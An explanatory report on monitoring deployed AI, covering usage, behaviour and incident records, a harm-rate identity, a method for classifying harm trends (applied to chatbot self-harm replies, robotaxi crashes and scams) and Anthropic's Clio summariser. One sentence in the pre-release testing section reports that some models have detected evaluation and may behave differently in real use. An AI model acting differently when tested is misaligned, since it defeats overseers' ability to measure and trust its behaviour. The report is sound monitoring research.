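# Combining Usage, Behaviour and Incident Records to Assess the Risks of Deployed AI

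## The three kinds of record and why none measures risk alone

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting evidence about an AI system after it has gone into use. Companies, governments and researchers do it to find out how often a system causes harm, how bad the harm is, and whether either is changing. The evidence comes in three kinds of record. A usage record covers who uses the system, how much and for what, and may come from server logs, surveys or company statistics. A behaviour record covers the system's outputs, the software tools it called, the actions it took as an agent, and any flags from an automated classifier (a program that sorts text into categories such as "possible fraud"). An incident record reports an event in which an AI system's development or use led to harm or to a breach of its limits. Collections of incident records sometimes also include near-misses, which are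 events that could have become incidents but did not.

Different organisations hold these records and mostly do not exchange them. This matters because no single kind of record is enough to estimate risk.

### One entry of each kind

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, runs other companies' AI models for paying customers through a service called Amazon Bedrock. Its documentation includes sample log entries that show roughly what a usage record contains. The sample in AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* covers a single call to a model. It lists the time (noon on 15 January 2024), an account number, a server region, the model (Claude Sonnet 4, from the developer Anthropic) and the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, going in (25) and coming out (150). AWS made the entry up, since its date is earlier than the May 2025 date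 in the model's identifier. Adding up millions of such entries gives the volume of use per account and per model, but shows what people use the model for only if the customer has attached tags to its calls or someone reads the text.

Another sample log entry, in AWS's *How do I check the number of tokens*, does contain the text. A user writes "Good morning." and Amazon's model Nova Pro returns the greeting and offers help, using 3 input tokens and 29 output tokens. The token counts are usage data and the reply is behaviour data, so one line of a log can belong to both records. In practice, the two records differ in which fields an analyst is allowed to read.

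The best-known public collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Both draw mainly on news reports. The AIID groups all reports on one event under one entry. It held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports on 13 October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search the database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm in a US user or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide. Readers can tell from such an entry how severe the harm was, but not how many similar conversations ended safely.

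Entries also vary greatly in how much they cover. One of the matches for 2025 is based on a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented personas, rather than on a single event. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of the number of harms, even without considering the harms missing from the records.

### Who holds which record

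Suppose a small company builds a homework-help app on one of Anthropic's models and buys access to the model through Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic is the developer, AWS is the host because it runs the model on its servers, and the small company is the deployer because it puts the model into a product.

The deployer has the most direct contact with users. It has their accounts and complaints, and it can also have the Bedrock logs, which go to its own AWS account. But AWS leaves this logging off by default, and even when a customer turns it on, it does not capture calls sent to some of AWS's other endpoints (the addresses to which software sends its requests). A company that never turned logging on may have no behaviour record beyond what its app saves.

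The records a host keeps depend on the model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS stores prompts and outputs for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days and may have people review them. For Claude Opus 4.8 it stores nothing, whatever setting the customer picks. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days, according to the European edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. This flagged traffic is a behaviour record, but it omits anything the classifier missed. The 30-day limit also means that if a family's story reaches a newspaper two months after the conversation, the host no longer has its copy.

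Anthropic, which made and tested the model, sees the least. AWS's *Data protection* states that model providers have no access to Bedrock logs or to customers' prompts and outputs. Anthropic presumably learns how much of its model AWS sells, but not what the homework app's users typed or how the model replied. This arrangement can change with little notice. An earlier version of AWS's *Data retention* described a setting that let Bedrock share such data with model developers, and certain models required it. The current version calls the setting legacy and states that developers receive no content. An analyst who had planned to get cloud data from the developer would have needed a new plan.

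The incident record usually begins outside all three companies, when a parent calls a journalist or a lawyer files a suit. Legal duties to report exist in few places and cover few events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from the AIID, AIM and a third public repository, found that every record came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and that none contained a child's own account. A journalist writing about the homework app may also not know whose model it runs on, and the incident record then lacks the one field that would connect it to the developer's tests.

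None of this is unique to AWS. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that drew on three workshops and 87 papers. Citing earlier work, it reports that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information, and it describes information sharing between them as immature. The situation is simpler when a single company fills every role, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, because that company holds at least the usage and behaviour records.

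Open weights, by contrast, can reduce usage records more than incident reports. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, lets anyone download and run it. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) points out that if the app maker rents servers from a cloud company, that company still receives and processes the data. On privately owned hardware, the hosts are small and scattered, which makes it difficult to collect usage data at scale. The homework app's maker could still keep logs, but the cloud company's call counts, classifier flags and 30-day store of prompts would all disappear. Incident reports would not disappear, or at least fewer of them would, because a fraud victim can go to the police wherever the model ran. The analyst would then have reports of harm without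 knowing how much use produced it.

### What a count of reports contains

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes this definition from the standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 and applies it to general-purpose AI. A usage record shows neither the likelihood nor the severity of harm. A behaviour record can show how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice but rarely whether anyone followed it. An incident record shows a lot about severity but almost nothing about likelihood, because it lists only reported harms and leaves out the uses that went well.

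Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count of incidents mixes up how much people use AI, how often a use does harm, and how readily harm gets reported. Their point can take the form of an identity:

expected reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

Exposure is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, such as conversations, agent runs or miles driven. Choosing the unit is a separate problem. The harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure, and the reporting probability is the chance that a harmful event enters a given incident record. Exposure times harm rate gives the total number of harmful events, and multiplying that total by the reporting probability gives the expected number that an analyst sees in the record.

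Here is an invented case in which all three factors move between one year and the next.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (uses) | 10 million | 20 million | × 2 |
| Harm rate (per million uses) | 5 | 4 | × 0.8 |
| Harmful events | 50 | 80 | × 1.6 |
| Reporting probability | 10% | 25% | × 2.5 |
| Expected reports | 5 | 20 | × 4 |
| Reports per million uses | 0.5 | 1 | × 2 |

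In this example, each use has become a fifth safer, but someone with only the incident and usage records would conclude that it has become twice as dangerous. The incident record shows that reports have quadrupled, and dividing reports by usage shows that reports per million uses have doubled.

Reports and exposure together determine only the product of the harm rate and the probability that a harmful event is reported. One report per million uses could mean 4 harmful events per million with a quarter reported, or 10 per million with a tenth reported. To choose between these, the analyst needs a separate estimate of the reporting probability or the harm rate. Behaviour records can help estimate the harm rate, but only indirectly, because the events are so rare. At 4 or 5 harmful events per million uses, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about 0.05 on average, so it would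 most likely contain none. Reviewers have to look for something more common that tends to precede the harm, such as a reply containing dangerous advice, and assume that the two rise and fall together.

Thirty more people came to harm in year 2 than in year 1, but the rate of harm fell. Anyone planning a helpline needs to know the number of people harmed, while a parent deciding whether to allow the app should care about the rate. A risk assessment that gives only one of these figures will mislead some readers.

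There are good reasons to expect changes like the jump in reporting from 10% to 25%. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an AI insurance proposal that includes an incident index, warns that public attention to AI raises the number of reports as usage grows, so the two correlate for reasons unrelated to harm. It also notes an opposite effect, in which individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. Company figures have a similar problem. The number of accounts that Anthropic bans depends partly on how much the company has invested in catching misuse. The probability that an incident is reported therefore changes over time, and not necessarily steadily. It can also move together with exposure, which is the worst case for anyone hoping that the bias will cancel out of a trend.

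The identity gives an expected number of reports, and small counts vary widely by chance. If harmful events occur independently and 5 reports are expected in a year, the actual number will fall between 1 and 10 in about 98% of years. The identity also counts all events equally, so an analyst who cares about severity has to apply it separately to deaths, injuries, financial losses and so on. Combining them would distort the result, because the reporting probability surely differs between them. Incident collections favour acute, legally visible and alarming events, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes of its own data, and seldom capture dependency or persuasion that builds up slowly. For such harms the reporting probability is close to zero, and it isn't clear what would count as one event.

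Even thorough testing before release cannot replace these records. It can give a first estimate of the harm rate, but only under test conditions. Rao and colleagues list reasons to doubt that such an estimate holds after release: the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, real users interact with a system in ways that laboratories do not reproduce, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability tests measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses. Tests also provide no information on exposure or reporting.

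### Linking the records

No single kind of record is enough, and Stein and colleagues argued in 2024 for combining them. They divide the evidence by who has it. Information on model integration and usage comes mostly from hosts, information on application usage mostly from the companies that build apps, and information on impacts and incidents mostly from outside observation. Their application usage category includes chat logs and tool use, so it covers both usage and behaviour as defined above. They propose that monitors link these kinds of information to one another, to assess risks more accurately, and link the result to specific mitigations, so that a finding leads to a changed safeguard or a corrected deployment.

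In hiring, for example, usage data might reveal that many companies screen applicants with the same few AI systems. Any bias in one of those systems would affect the same applicants at every company that uses it, a pattern that no single company's records would show. A regulator could combine the usage data with incident reports of discrimination to decide which systems to examine first.

The paper includes a table of data points that governments could start requesting, with the drawbacks of each. Hosts could report the volume of model use by industry code, which would reveal heavy reliance on AI in a critical sector but might also reveal commercially sensitive gaps in the market. App makers could supply anonymised chat logs from consenting users to help researchers study flattery, over-reliance and failed safeguards, but people who know they are sharing their chats are not a typical sample.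 Companies could also publish how many requests they decline and how many accounts they close. Stein and colleagues see a perverse incentive in this, because a company that must report the misuse it detects has a reason to detect less. In the identity, the duty to report would lower the reporting probability.

This is a position paper, and its evidence comes from other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration links population-level data on a drug's effects to individual doctors' observations, and can use the combined evidence to add a warning label or, in extreme cases, withdraw the drug. Transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries, which suggests that how well monitoring works depends on the institutions around it. Stein and colleagues say that analysts can use the combined data to infer causal connections between AI use and its effects on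 society, but the paper gives no procedure for matching a host's usage volumes to an incident report or for showing that one caused the other.

In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues listed as an open problem how monitoring can "systematically collect and link data" on integration, usage and real-world impacts, so as to inform and check a risk analysis. They sorted every problem into one of three classes: scientists lack a consensus, the problem fits poorly with established risk management, or everyone agrees on what to do and organisations fail to do it. They classed linking records as a poor fit, and giving companies an incentive to monitor as a failure to implement. So in their view, the difficulty of linking records goes beyond companies' reluctance to monitor.

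Under established standards, an organisation should compare the outcomes it predicted with those that occurred, which is possible only if someone has both. In the homework app's case, Anthropic made the prediction, while the evidence on outcomes is scattered between AWS, a small company and the press. Most established AI standards also predate general-purpose models and address systems with a narrow purpose, whose uses and harms are easier to anticipate. For general-purpose models, Ziosi and colleagues find that analysts often have to reconstruct usage from voluntary self-reports, surveys and public registries, and that reporting to incident databases is not compulsory and the databases are incompatible with one another.

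The label is debatable, because voluntary reporting and incompatible databases look a lot like ordinary failures of implementation, and legislation could partly fix both. It could do much less about a model running on private hardware, where there is no host to send the data.

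## Defining a question and estimating harm per use from public data

Analysts outside the AI companies need a method that does not depend on hosts, developers and deployers linking their records. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, but it prescribes no method for analysing the results. Mengesha and colleagues propose one that needs only public data. The analyst writes a precise question, estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, and classifies the two trends together. They say one question takes an hour or two, which is quick enough to try the method on many kinds of harm.

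### Writing the question

Nobody can answer "Are chatbots becoming more dangerous for people in crisis?" by counting, because the question doesn't specify who is at risk or what danger means. A monitoring question specifies both by naming a subject (who or what is at risk), an opportunity (what exposes the subject to harm), a risk event (a countable harm) and a timeframe. The format comes from PICO, a template doctors use to turn a clinical problem into a question that studies can answer.

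The paper's main example concerns chatbots and self-harm. The subject is a conversation between a US user and a chatbot, and the opportunity arises when the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The timeframe is a calendar year, and the comparison is between 2024 and 2025.

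"Harm" here means a bad reply, whether or not the user was later injured, so the estimates run into millions. They don't address whether chatbots cause self-harm. One person can also be counted many times, and teenagers are pooled with adults, although most of the widely reported suicides involve teenagers. A question about teenagers alone would be closer to those cases but harder to answer. If a question is too narrow, a search of an incident database returns few full matches and many partial ones. For instance, a search for completed suicides among teenagers would mostly return cases involving adults or attempted suicides. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the analyst should broaden the question.

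### Estimating harm and exposure

The analyst then needs four numbers: harm and exposure in each of the two periods. The method grades the evidence for each number.

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement from an authoritative source | Crash reports filed with a regulator |
| 2 | Combining proxies, which are partial or indirect measures | User counts multiplied by a survey percentage |
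| 3 | Asking experts for a plausible range | An expert panel, where no public figures exist |
| 4 | Abstaining | The experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, or they cannot agree |

Confidence in the final result equals confidence in the weakest estimate behind it. Declining to give an estimate is also a finding, because it shows that public evidence cannot establish even the order of magnitude. Incident databases give a lower bound, since the true harm cannot be less than the harm already recorded, but they rarely supply the estimate.

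The directions in which the harm rate and exposure move then place the question in one of four trajectories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm rate rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm rate falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

A question is unclassifiable if the analyst cannot estimate one of the trends or cannot tell it apart from no change. The labels describe direction, not scale, so a harm labelled "mitigating" may still be growing in total.

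Self-driving cars are a relatively easy case. US operators must report certain crashes to the road safety regulator, whose records, which are Tier 1 evidence, list 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, mostly property damage. Mengesha and colleagues estimated exposure at 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025 by combining an industry association's mileage figures with milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator. The rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles, so the trajectory is mitigating.

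The least certain input is Waymo's share of all autonomous driving. The estimate averages the results from two figures for that share, 49% and 68%. Using only one of them would put the 2025 rate at roughly 4.4 or 7.5, and either would still be a decrease from 2024.

Comparing two periods also cancels out underreporting, but only if the probability that a harm is reported stays the same. If a source misses 90% of harms in both years, each count is ten times too low but their ratio is correct.

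### Choosing the unit of exposure

Miles driven are an obvious unit of use for cars. Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that most uses of AI have no such unit. The essay grew out of his advisory work on the project behind this method. He cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems in hiring, but nobody knows how many individual decisions AI shapes. For deepfakes, the unit could be the files generated, the people who see them, or the settings in which one could do damage.

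Santoro's hardest case is healthcare, where he compares three units for counting use. Counting every model output captures all of the system's activity. But a single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, mostly in the background, and researchers cannot use hospital records to trace a patient's outcome to one of them. Counting AI-assisted decisions, in which a clinician responds to a recommendation, reflects actual care more closely. Most electronic health records do not flag these decisions, though better logging could fix that. Counting patient encounters in which any AI system was active is easiest with existing data, but it gives an encounter where AI did something trivial the same weight as one where it drove the diagnosis.

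Each unit gives a different rate for the same harms, and the choice of unit can also reverse the trend, for example if a hospital's supplier switches on many more background alerts from one year to the next.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed | 10 | 15 | |
| Model outputs | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | |
| AI-assisted decisions | 20,000 | 30,000 | |
| Encounters with AI active | 10,000 | 12,000 | |
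| Harm per million outputs | 10 | 5 | −50% |
| Harm per 10,000 decisions | 5 | 5 | none |
| Harm per 10,000 encounters | 10 | 12.5 | +25% |

The rate of harm is falling per output, rising per encounter and unchanged per decision. All three calculations are correct. The per-output rate is the least useful to a hospital, because alerts that nobody acts on enlarge the denominator without making any patient safer. A supplier reporting on its own product might prefer this rate because those alerts lower it. An analyst should choose the unit before seeing the results, and should probably report a second one as well.

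### Chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025

No public source reports how many conversations the self-harm question covers, so Mengesha and colleagues combined proxies. The most important one comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, roughly the figure in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, that is 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also reported that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The percentage of users is three times the percentage of messages, and the two definitions also differ slightly.

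The estimate uses the figure for users. For December 2025 the calculation goes roughly like this:

1. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users, of whom about 18%, or 153 million, were in the US.
2. ChatGPT received about 63% of web traffic to the main chatbots. Dividing by that share gives 243 million weekly US users across all chatbots.
3. Taking 0.15% of them, and counting one conversation each, gives about 365,000 relevant conversations a week, or 1.6 million in the month.
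4. If 8% of those conversations contained undesired replies, the month's harm was about 127,000 conversations.

Mengesha and colleagues did this for every month from January 2024, when the total was about 34 million weekly US users, and filled gaps in the data with straight lines. They took the share of undesired replies from OpenAI's comparisons of its successive default models. It is 60% up to July 2025, 20% in August and September after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, when OpenAI updated GPT-5. The yearly sums are:

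| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (relevant conversations) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harm (those with undesired replies) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm rate | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

They classify the trajectory as mitigating, with medium confidence. Relevant conversations became less likely to go badly, but the number that went badly rose by about 1.6 million.

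The proxies do not match the question exactly. OpenAI's 0.15% covers explicit signs of planning or intent, but the question covers anyone seeking support about self-harm, so the exposure estimate is probably too low. OpenAI's "undesired" replies are those that do not fully comply with its guidelines, a broader category than failing to discourage suicide, which raises the harm estimate. OpenAI also measured the 0.15% only once and warned that it might change materially. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new percentage.

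### Floors from incident databases

The incident databases should give a lower bound for these estimates. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AIID. It found only the two suicides for 2024 but twelve matching entries for 2025, and it estimated the harm in those twelve at between 10,014 and 110,025.

Almost all of the increase comes from two of the twelve 2025 entries, not from chatbots becoming thousands of times more harmful in a year. Six of the entries concern individuals, three report safety tests, and three are composite stories, meaning articles about a pattern rather than an event. The two entries behind the increase are both composite stories. One reviews chatbot personas designed to promote various harms, and the other reports an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's number describes people at risk, which is exposure,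 but the total counts it as harm.

The 0.15% figure apparently comes from the same statement. Mengesha and colleagues note that the floor and the main estimate both rise, but this agreement means little if both rely on OpenAI's disclosure. Their search procedure is also supposed to give no result when either year has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 has only two.

Composite stories affect AIM differently. A typical one is the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), which covers several lawsuits in a single entry and mentions suicides without being about any one of them. Articles like this repeat deaths that already have their own entries. In AIM, Mengesha and colleagues found 8 full matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composites and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, with a harm count of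 four. These lower bounds are so far below the millions in the main estimate that they barely affect the classification.

### Where the fall in the harm rate comes from

The harm estimate is exposure multiplied by the assumed share of undesired replies, so dividing it by exposure returns that share. The rate of 0.60 for 2024 is the assumed 60%, and the rate of 0.33 for 2025 is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by chatbot use in each part of the year. The fall therefore comes from what OpenAI reported about its own models. Mengesha and colleagues apply those figures to every other chatbot, and to early 2024, which predates the oldest model OpenAI reported on.

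The percentages are hard to believe as absolute levels because they come from tests for which OpenAI deliberately picked conversations likely to go wrong. The company states that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) calls undesired replies in sensitive situations extremely rare in real use, though its measurements had wide error bars.

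*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of the mental health chatbot Ash written mostly by employees of its maker, shows how much a test result can depend on the test. Ash gave harmful answers to 0.4% of self-harm prompts, and to 10% once the testers added that the request was for a presentation. The study also sampled 20,000 real conversations and found three about self-harm in which Ash offered no crisis resources. Clinicians who read a random 600 found that 1% concerned suicide or self-harm, which suggests about 200 such conversations in the full sample and a failure rate of around 1.5%. The true rate may be higher, because the search could have missed some failures, and ChatGPT's rate may differ. Still, the 2.4 million and 4 million figures are best read as an index, not as counts of dangerous conversations.

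An index can show the right trend even if its level is wrong. The drop from 20% to 8% in October 2025 has some support from OpenAI's tests, in which non-compliant replies fell from 23% to 9%. The company also estimated that such replies fell by 65% in real use. Its narrower tests are less clear. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) scored the August version at 0.874 and the October version at 0.933 on conversations involving intent to self-harm, where 1 is perfect. Two weeks later, the GPT-5.1 document gave both versions 0.893, possibly because OpenAI had revised the test. In a companion test on self-harm instructions, the October version still scored higher.

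Much less evidence supports the step from 60% to 20% in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the new default model did better than GPT-4o on some kinds of prohibited content and worse on others, and it does not list self-harm among the significant improvements. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested both models with prompts on suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and similar topics. According to Futurism, GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts, more than GPT-4o did.

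In OpenAI's one numerical comparison with GPT-4o on self-harm, clinicians judged that the October version of GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers, which means GPT-4o gave about twice as many. The assumed fall from 60% to 8% would instead mean that GPT-4o gave more than seven times as many.

With the 52% and the 65% in place of the assumed shares, the harm rate falls by about 11% between the two years instead of 44%, and total harm rises about 2.6-fold instead of 1.7-fold. This version is no better as an estimate, because it mixes a clinicians' test with a measurement of real use. But both versions rest on figures from the same company page, and only one shows a large fall in the harm rate.

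The share may also not have stayed at 8% after October. Stamatis and colleagues repeated the campaign group's self-harm prompts on later models and got harmful answers 12% of the time from GPT-5, 44% from GPT-5.1 and 29% from GPT-5.2. However, they used OpenAI's developer interface, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards. OpenAI's early measurements in ChatGPT showed no clear change on self-harm from October's model to GPT-5.1 Instant. In 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on its self-harm tests.

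### Yearly totals and double-counted users

Yearly totals also don't show what happened within 2025. Readers can approximately rebuild the monthly series from the published inputs, but the rebuilt sums are a few per cent higher than the published ones.

| Period | Relevant conversations | Assumed undesired share | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.2 million | 60% | 2.5 million |
| January to July 2025 | 5.5 million | 60% | 3.3 million |
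| August and September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October to December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |

Monthly harm rises from about 130,000 conversations in January 2024 to about 650,000 in July 2025, then falls back to about 130,000 by December. Total harm falls by more than half between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, but rises by two thirds between the two full years. The trajectory is mitigating in both comparisons, but someone planning a crisis line would draw opposite conclusions from them. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a spike and reversal within a period.

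Dividing ChatGPT's users by its share of web traffic also overstates the number of chatbot users, because it treats visits as people and counts someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini twice. This method gives 243 million weekly US users for December 2025, while the paper's figure for US adults who use the internet at all is 249 million. Some of the 243 million would be teenagers, but it still isn't plausible that nearly everyone online used a chatbot every week.

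This has only a small effect on the results. Counting only ChatGPT's own US users lowers the December figure to 153 million and the growth in exposure from threefold to 2.7-fold. The harm rate hardly changes because the user counts cancel out. Since the question is about conversations, a person who discusses suicide with two chatbots should count twice.

### What the published percentages mean

Mengesha and colleagues also ran a simulation to show how uncertain the classification is. The analyst gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true value lies between half and double the estimate with 95% probability. For the self-harm question, they chose 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. The simulation repeatedly draws all four numbers at random and classifies each draw. A draw is unclassifiable if either trend is within about 5% of no change. They report that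 58.6% of draws were mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

These are not the shares of draws that landed in each class. A calculation from the stated factors puts about 82% of draws in mitigating, 14% in escalating and only 4% in unclassifiable. The difference comes from an adjustment described in the paper's appendix. For each trend, the simulation takes the share of draws that rise and the share that fall, and subtracts the smaller from the larger:

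directional confidence = | P(trend rises) − P(trend falls) |

This measure is 1 when every draw agrees on the direction and 0 when the draws split evenly. It is close to 1 for exposure, which rises in practically every draw, and 0.82 − 0.14 for the harm rate, or about 0.69 using unrounded figures. The product of the two, 0.69, is the most the four trajectories can share, and the remaining 31% becomes "unclassifiable". Dividing the 0.69 in the ratio 82 to 14 gives 59% and 10%, within a percentage point of the published numbers.

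Without the adjustment, a trend that rises in half the draws and falls in the other half would look classifiable, because almost every draw has a clear direction. But the output is easy to misread. On the chosen inputs, the probability that the harm rate fell at all is about 84%, and a reader who sees "58.6% mitigating" will think that probability is much lower.

The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although one estimate is a multiple of the other. If ChatGPT had fewer US users than assumed, both estimates are too high by the same proportion and the harm rate does not change. If the factor of 2 uncertainty in harm already includes the factor of 1.5 in exposure, allowing for this shared error gives about 80% mitigating, 15% unclassifiable and 5% escalating. The paper's method therefore understates how strongly its inputs support a fall in the harm rate.

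The main difficulty is those inputs. With the alternative shares calculated from OpenAI's 52% and 65% figures, the paper's procedure returns about 84% unclassifiable. No uncertainty factor was chosen with that possibility in mind, and Mengesha and colleagues give no formal rule for choosing the factors. It seems fair to conclude that relevant conversations roughly tripled and that OpenAI's default model probably improved in October 2025. The evidence is not strong enough to conclude that the harm rate across all US chatbots fell by nearly half.

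### Cyberattacks and deepfake scams

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify two of their questions about deliberate harm. One is how many large financial firms suffer data breaches after AI-enabled cyberattacks. Their main source, an annual report by the telecoms company Verizon, shows breaches falling from 117 to 50 at large financial firms between the two periods, but rising from 927 to 1,300 across the whole financial sector. Verizon's contributors change from year to year, and most of the breaches are at firms of unknown size, so it is unclear whether breaches at large firms rose or fell.

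Exposure is even harder to estimate, because it should include attacks that failed and attacks that nobody noticed. Of the recorded incidents at large firms, 87% in one period and 96% in the next were actual breaches. Attackers surely do not succeed that often. Firms most likely deal with failed attacks internally and don't report them to Verizon. There is also no source that separates attacks that used AI from those that did not. Mengesha and colleagues assume that practically all sophisticated attacks now use AI, which makes the question one about cyberattacks in general.

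The other question is how many US residents lose money to investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Only the 2025 report counts complaints that mention AI (about 4,400), so the reports can't show whether AI-related complaints also rose. Older survey research suggests that only about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or a consumer organisation, so the true number of victims would be roughly twenty times the number who complain.

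Harm and exposure are probably both rising in this case, but the data do not show which is rising faster. Whether the harm rate is rising depends on how exposure is measured. The number of adults online has been flat since 2023, and harm per adult online has risen by about half. Mengesha and colleagues classify a rising harm rate with flat exposure as "escalating". Harm per scam attempt, however, may well be falling. Security companies report increases ranging from fourfold to 1,300%, but for different kinds of deepfake over different periods. On that basis, Mengesha and colleagues think "mitigating" is more likely than not to be the right category, but they decline to classify the case.

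The missing number is how many people the scammers approached, so better counts of victims would not settle this. For fraud with cloned voices, Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining census data with surveys that ask people whether they have encountered such a scam. Asking the same question about deepfake investment scams, in the same words every year, would give a rough denominator.

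## Measuring use and model behaviour

Yearly surveys can measure how often people encounter AI systems. The conversations held by chatbot companies are much more detailed, but the companies can't publish them, and nobody could read them all. Outside analysts work from summaries, samples and surveys, which count different things and leave out different people. Records of model behaviour have similar gaps. Software also does most of the reading, and when a behaviour is rare, the software can flag more false cases than real ones.

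### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built Clio to learn what people use Claude for without having staff read their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process in which language models do the reading:

1. A model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into clusters.
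3. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads examples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the thousands of clusters into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can go from "writing assistance" down to help with a dark comedy.

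Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real chats are messier than chats written to fit a category, so Clio is probably less accurate on them. Running it costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

The first published results covered a million conversations on the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, at just over 10%. The sample left out business plans and all traffic through the API, the interface that lets other companies' software call the model, so it would not include the homework app described earlier.

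Clio is also poor at detecting rare harms, because it deletes clusters below a minimum size. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's summaries, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum. A harm that occurs in 4 conversations per million would appear about four times in a sample of a million, and Clio would delete the cluster even if it had grouped all four correctly. Anthropic turns the minimum off for its own safety investigations and can trace those results to individual accounts, but only a few authorised staff see them. Even then, Clio finds patterns rather than single cases. In one investigation, it found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a coordinated operation, which Anthropic banned.

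### Other sources of usage data

Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, uses Clio to match conversations to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. Its September 2025 edition added a sample of API traffic. Customers handed over a whole task in 77% of the API transcripts, compared with about half of the conversations on Claude.ai. An analyst with only the consumer data would have underestimated how much work people delegate to Claude without supervising each step.

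OpenAI's counterpart is *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji and colleagues (2025). It uses automated classifiers on about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and reports the results as shares of messages. The share unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. But the study covers only consumer plans. If employers moved staff to business plans during that year, some work messages would have left the sample even if people used ChatGPT for work as much as before.

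Outsiders can read actual conversations in a few public datasets. WildChat contains chats from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where visitors try out and compare chatbots. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on both and found that WildChat had many requests for image-generation prompts, while LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations that tested what the models could and would do. Neither is a fair sample of ordinary users, but an analyst can use them to try out a method before asking a company to run it on private data.

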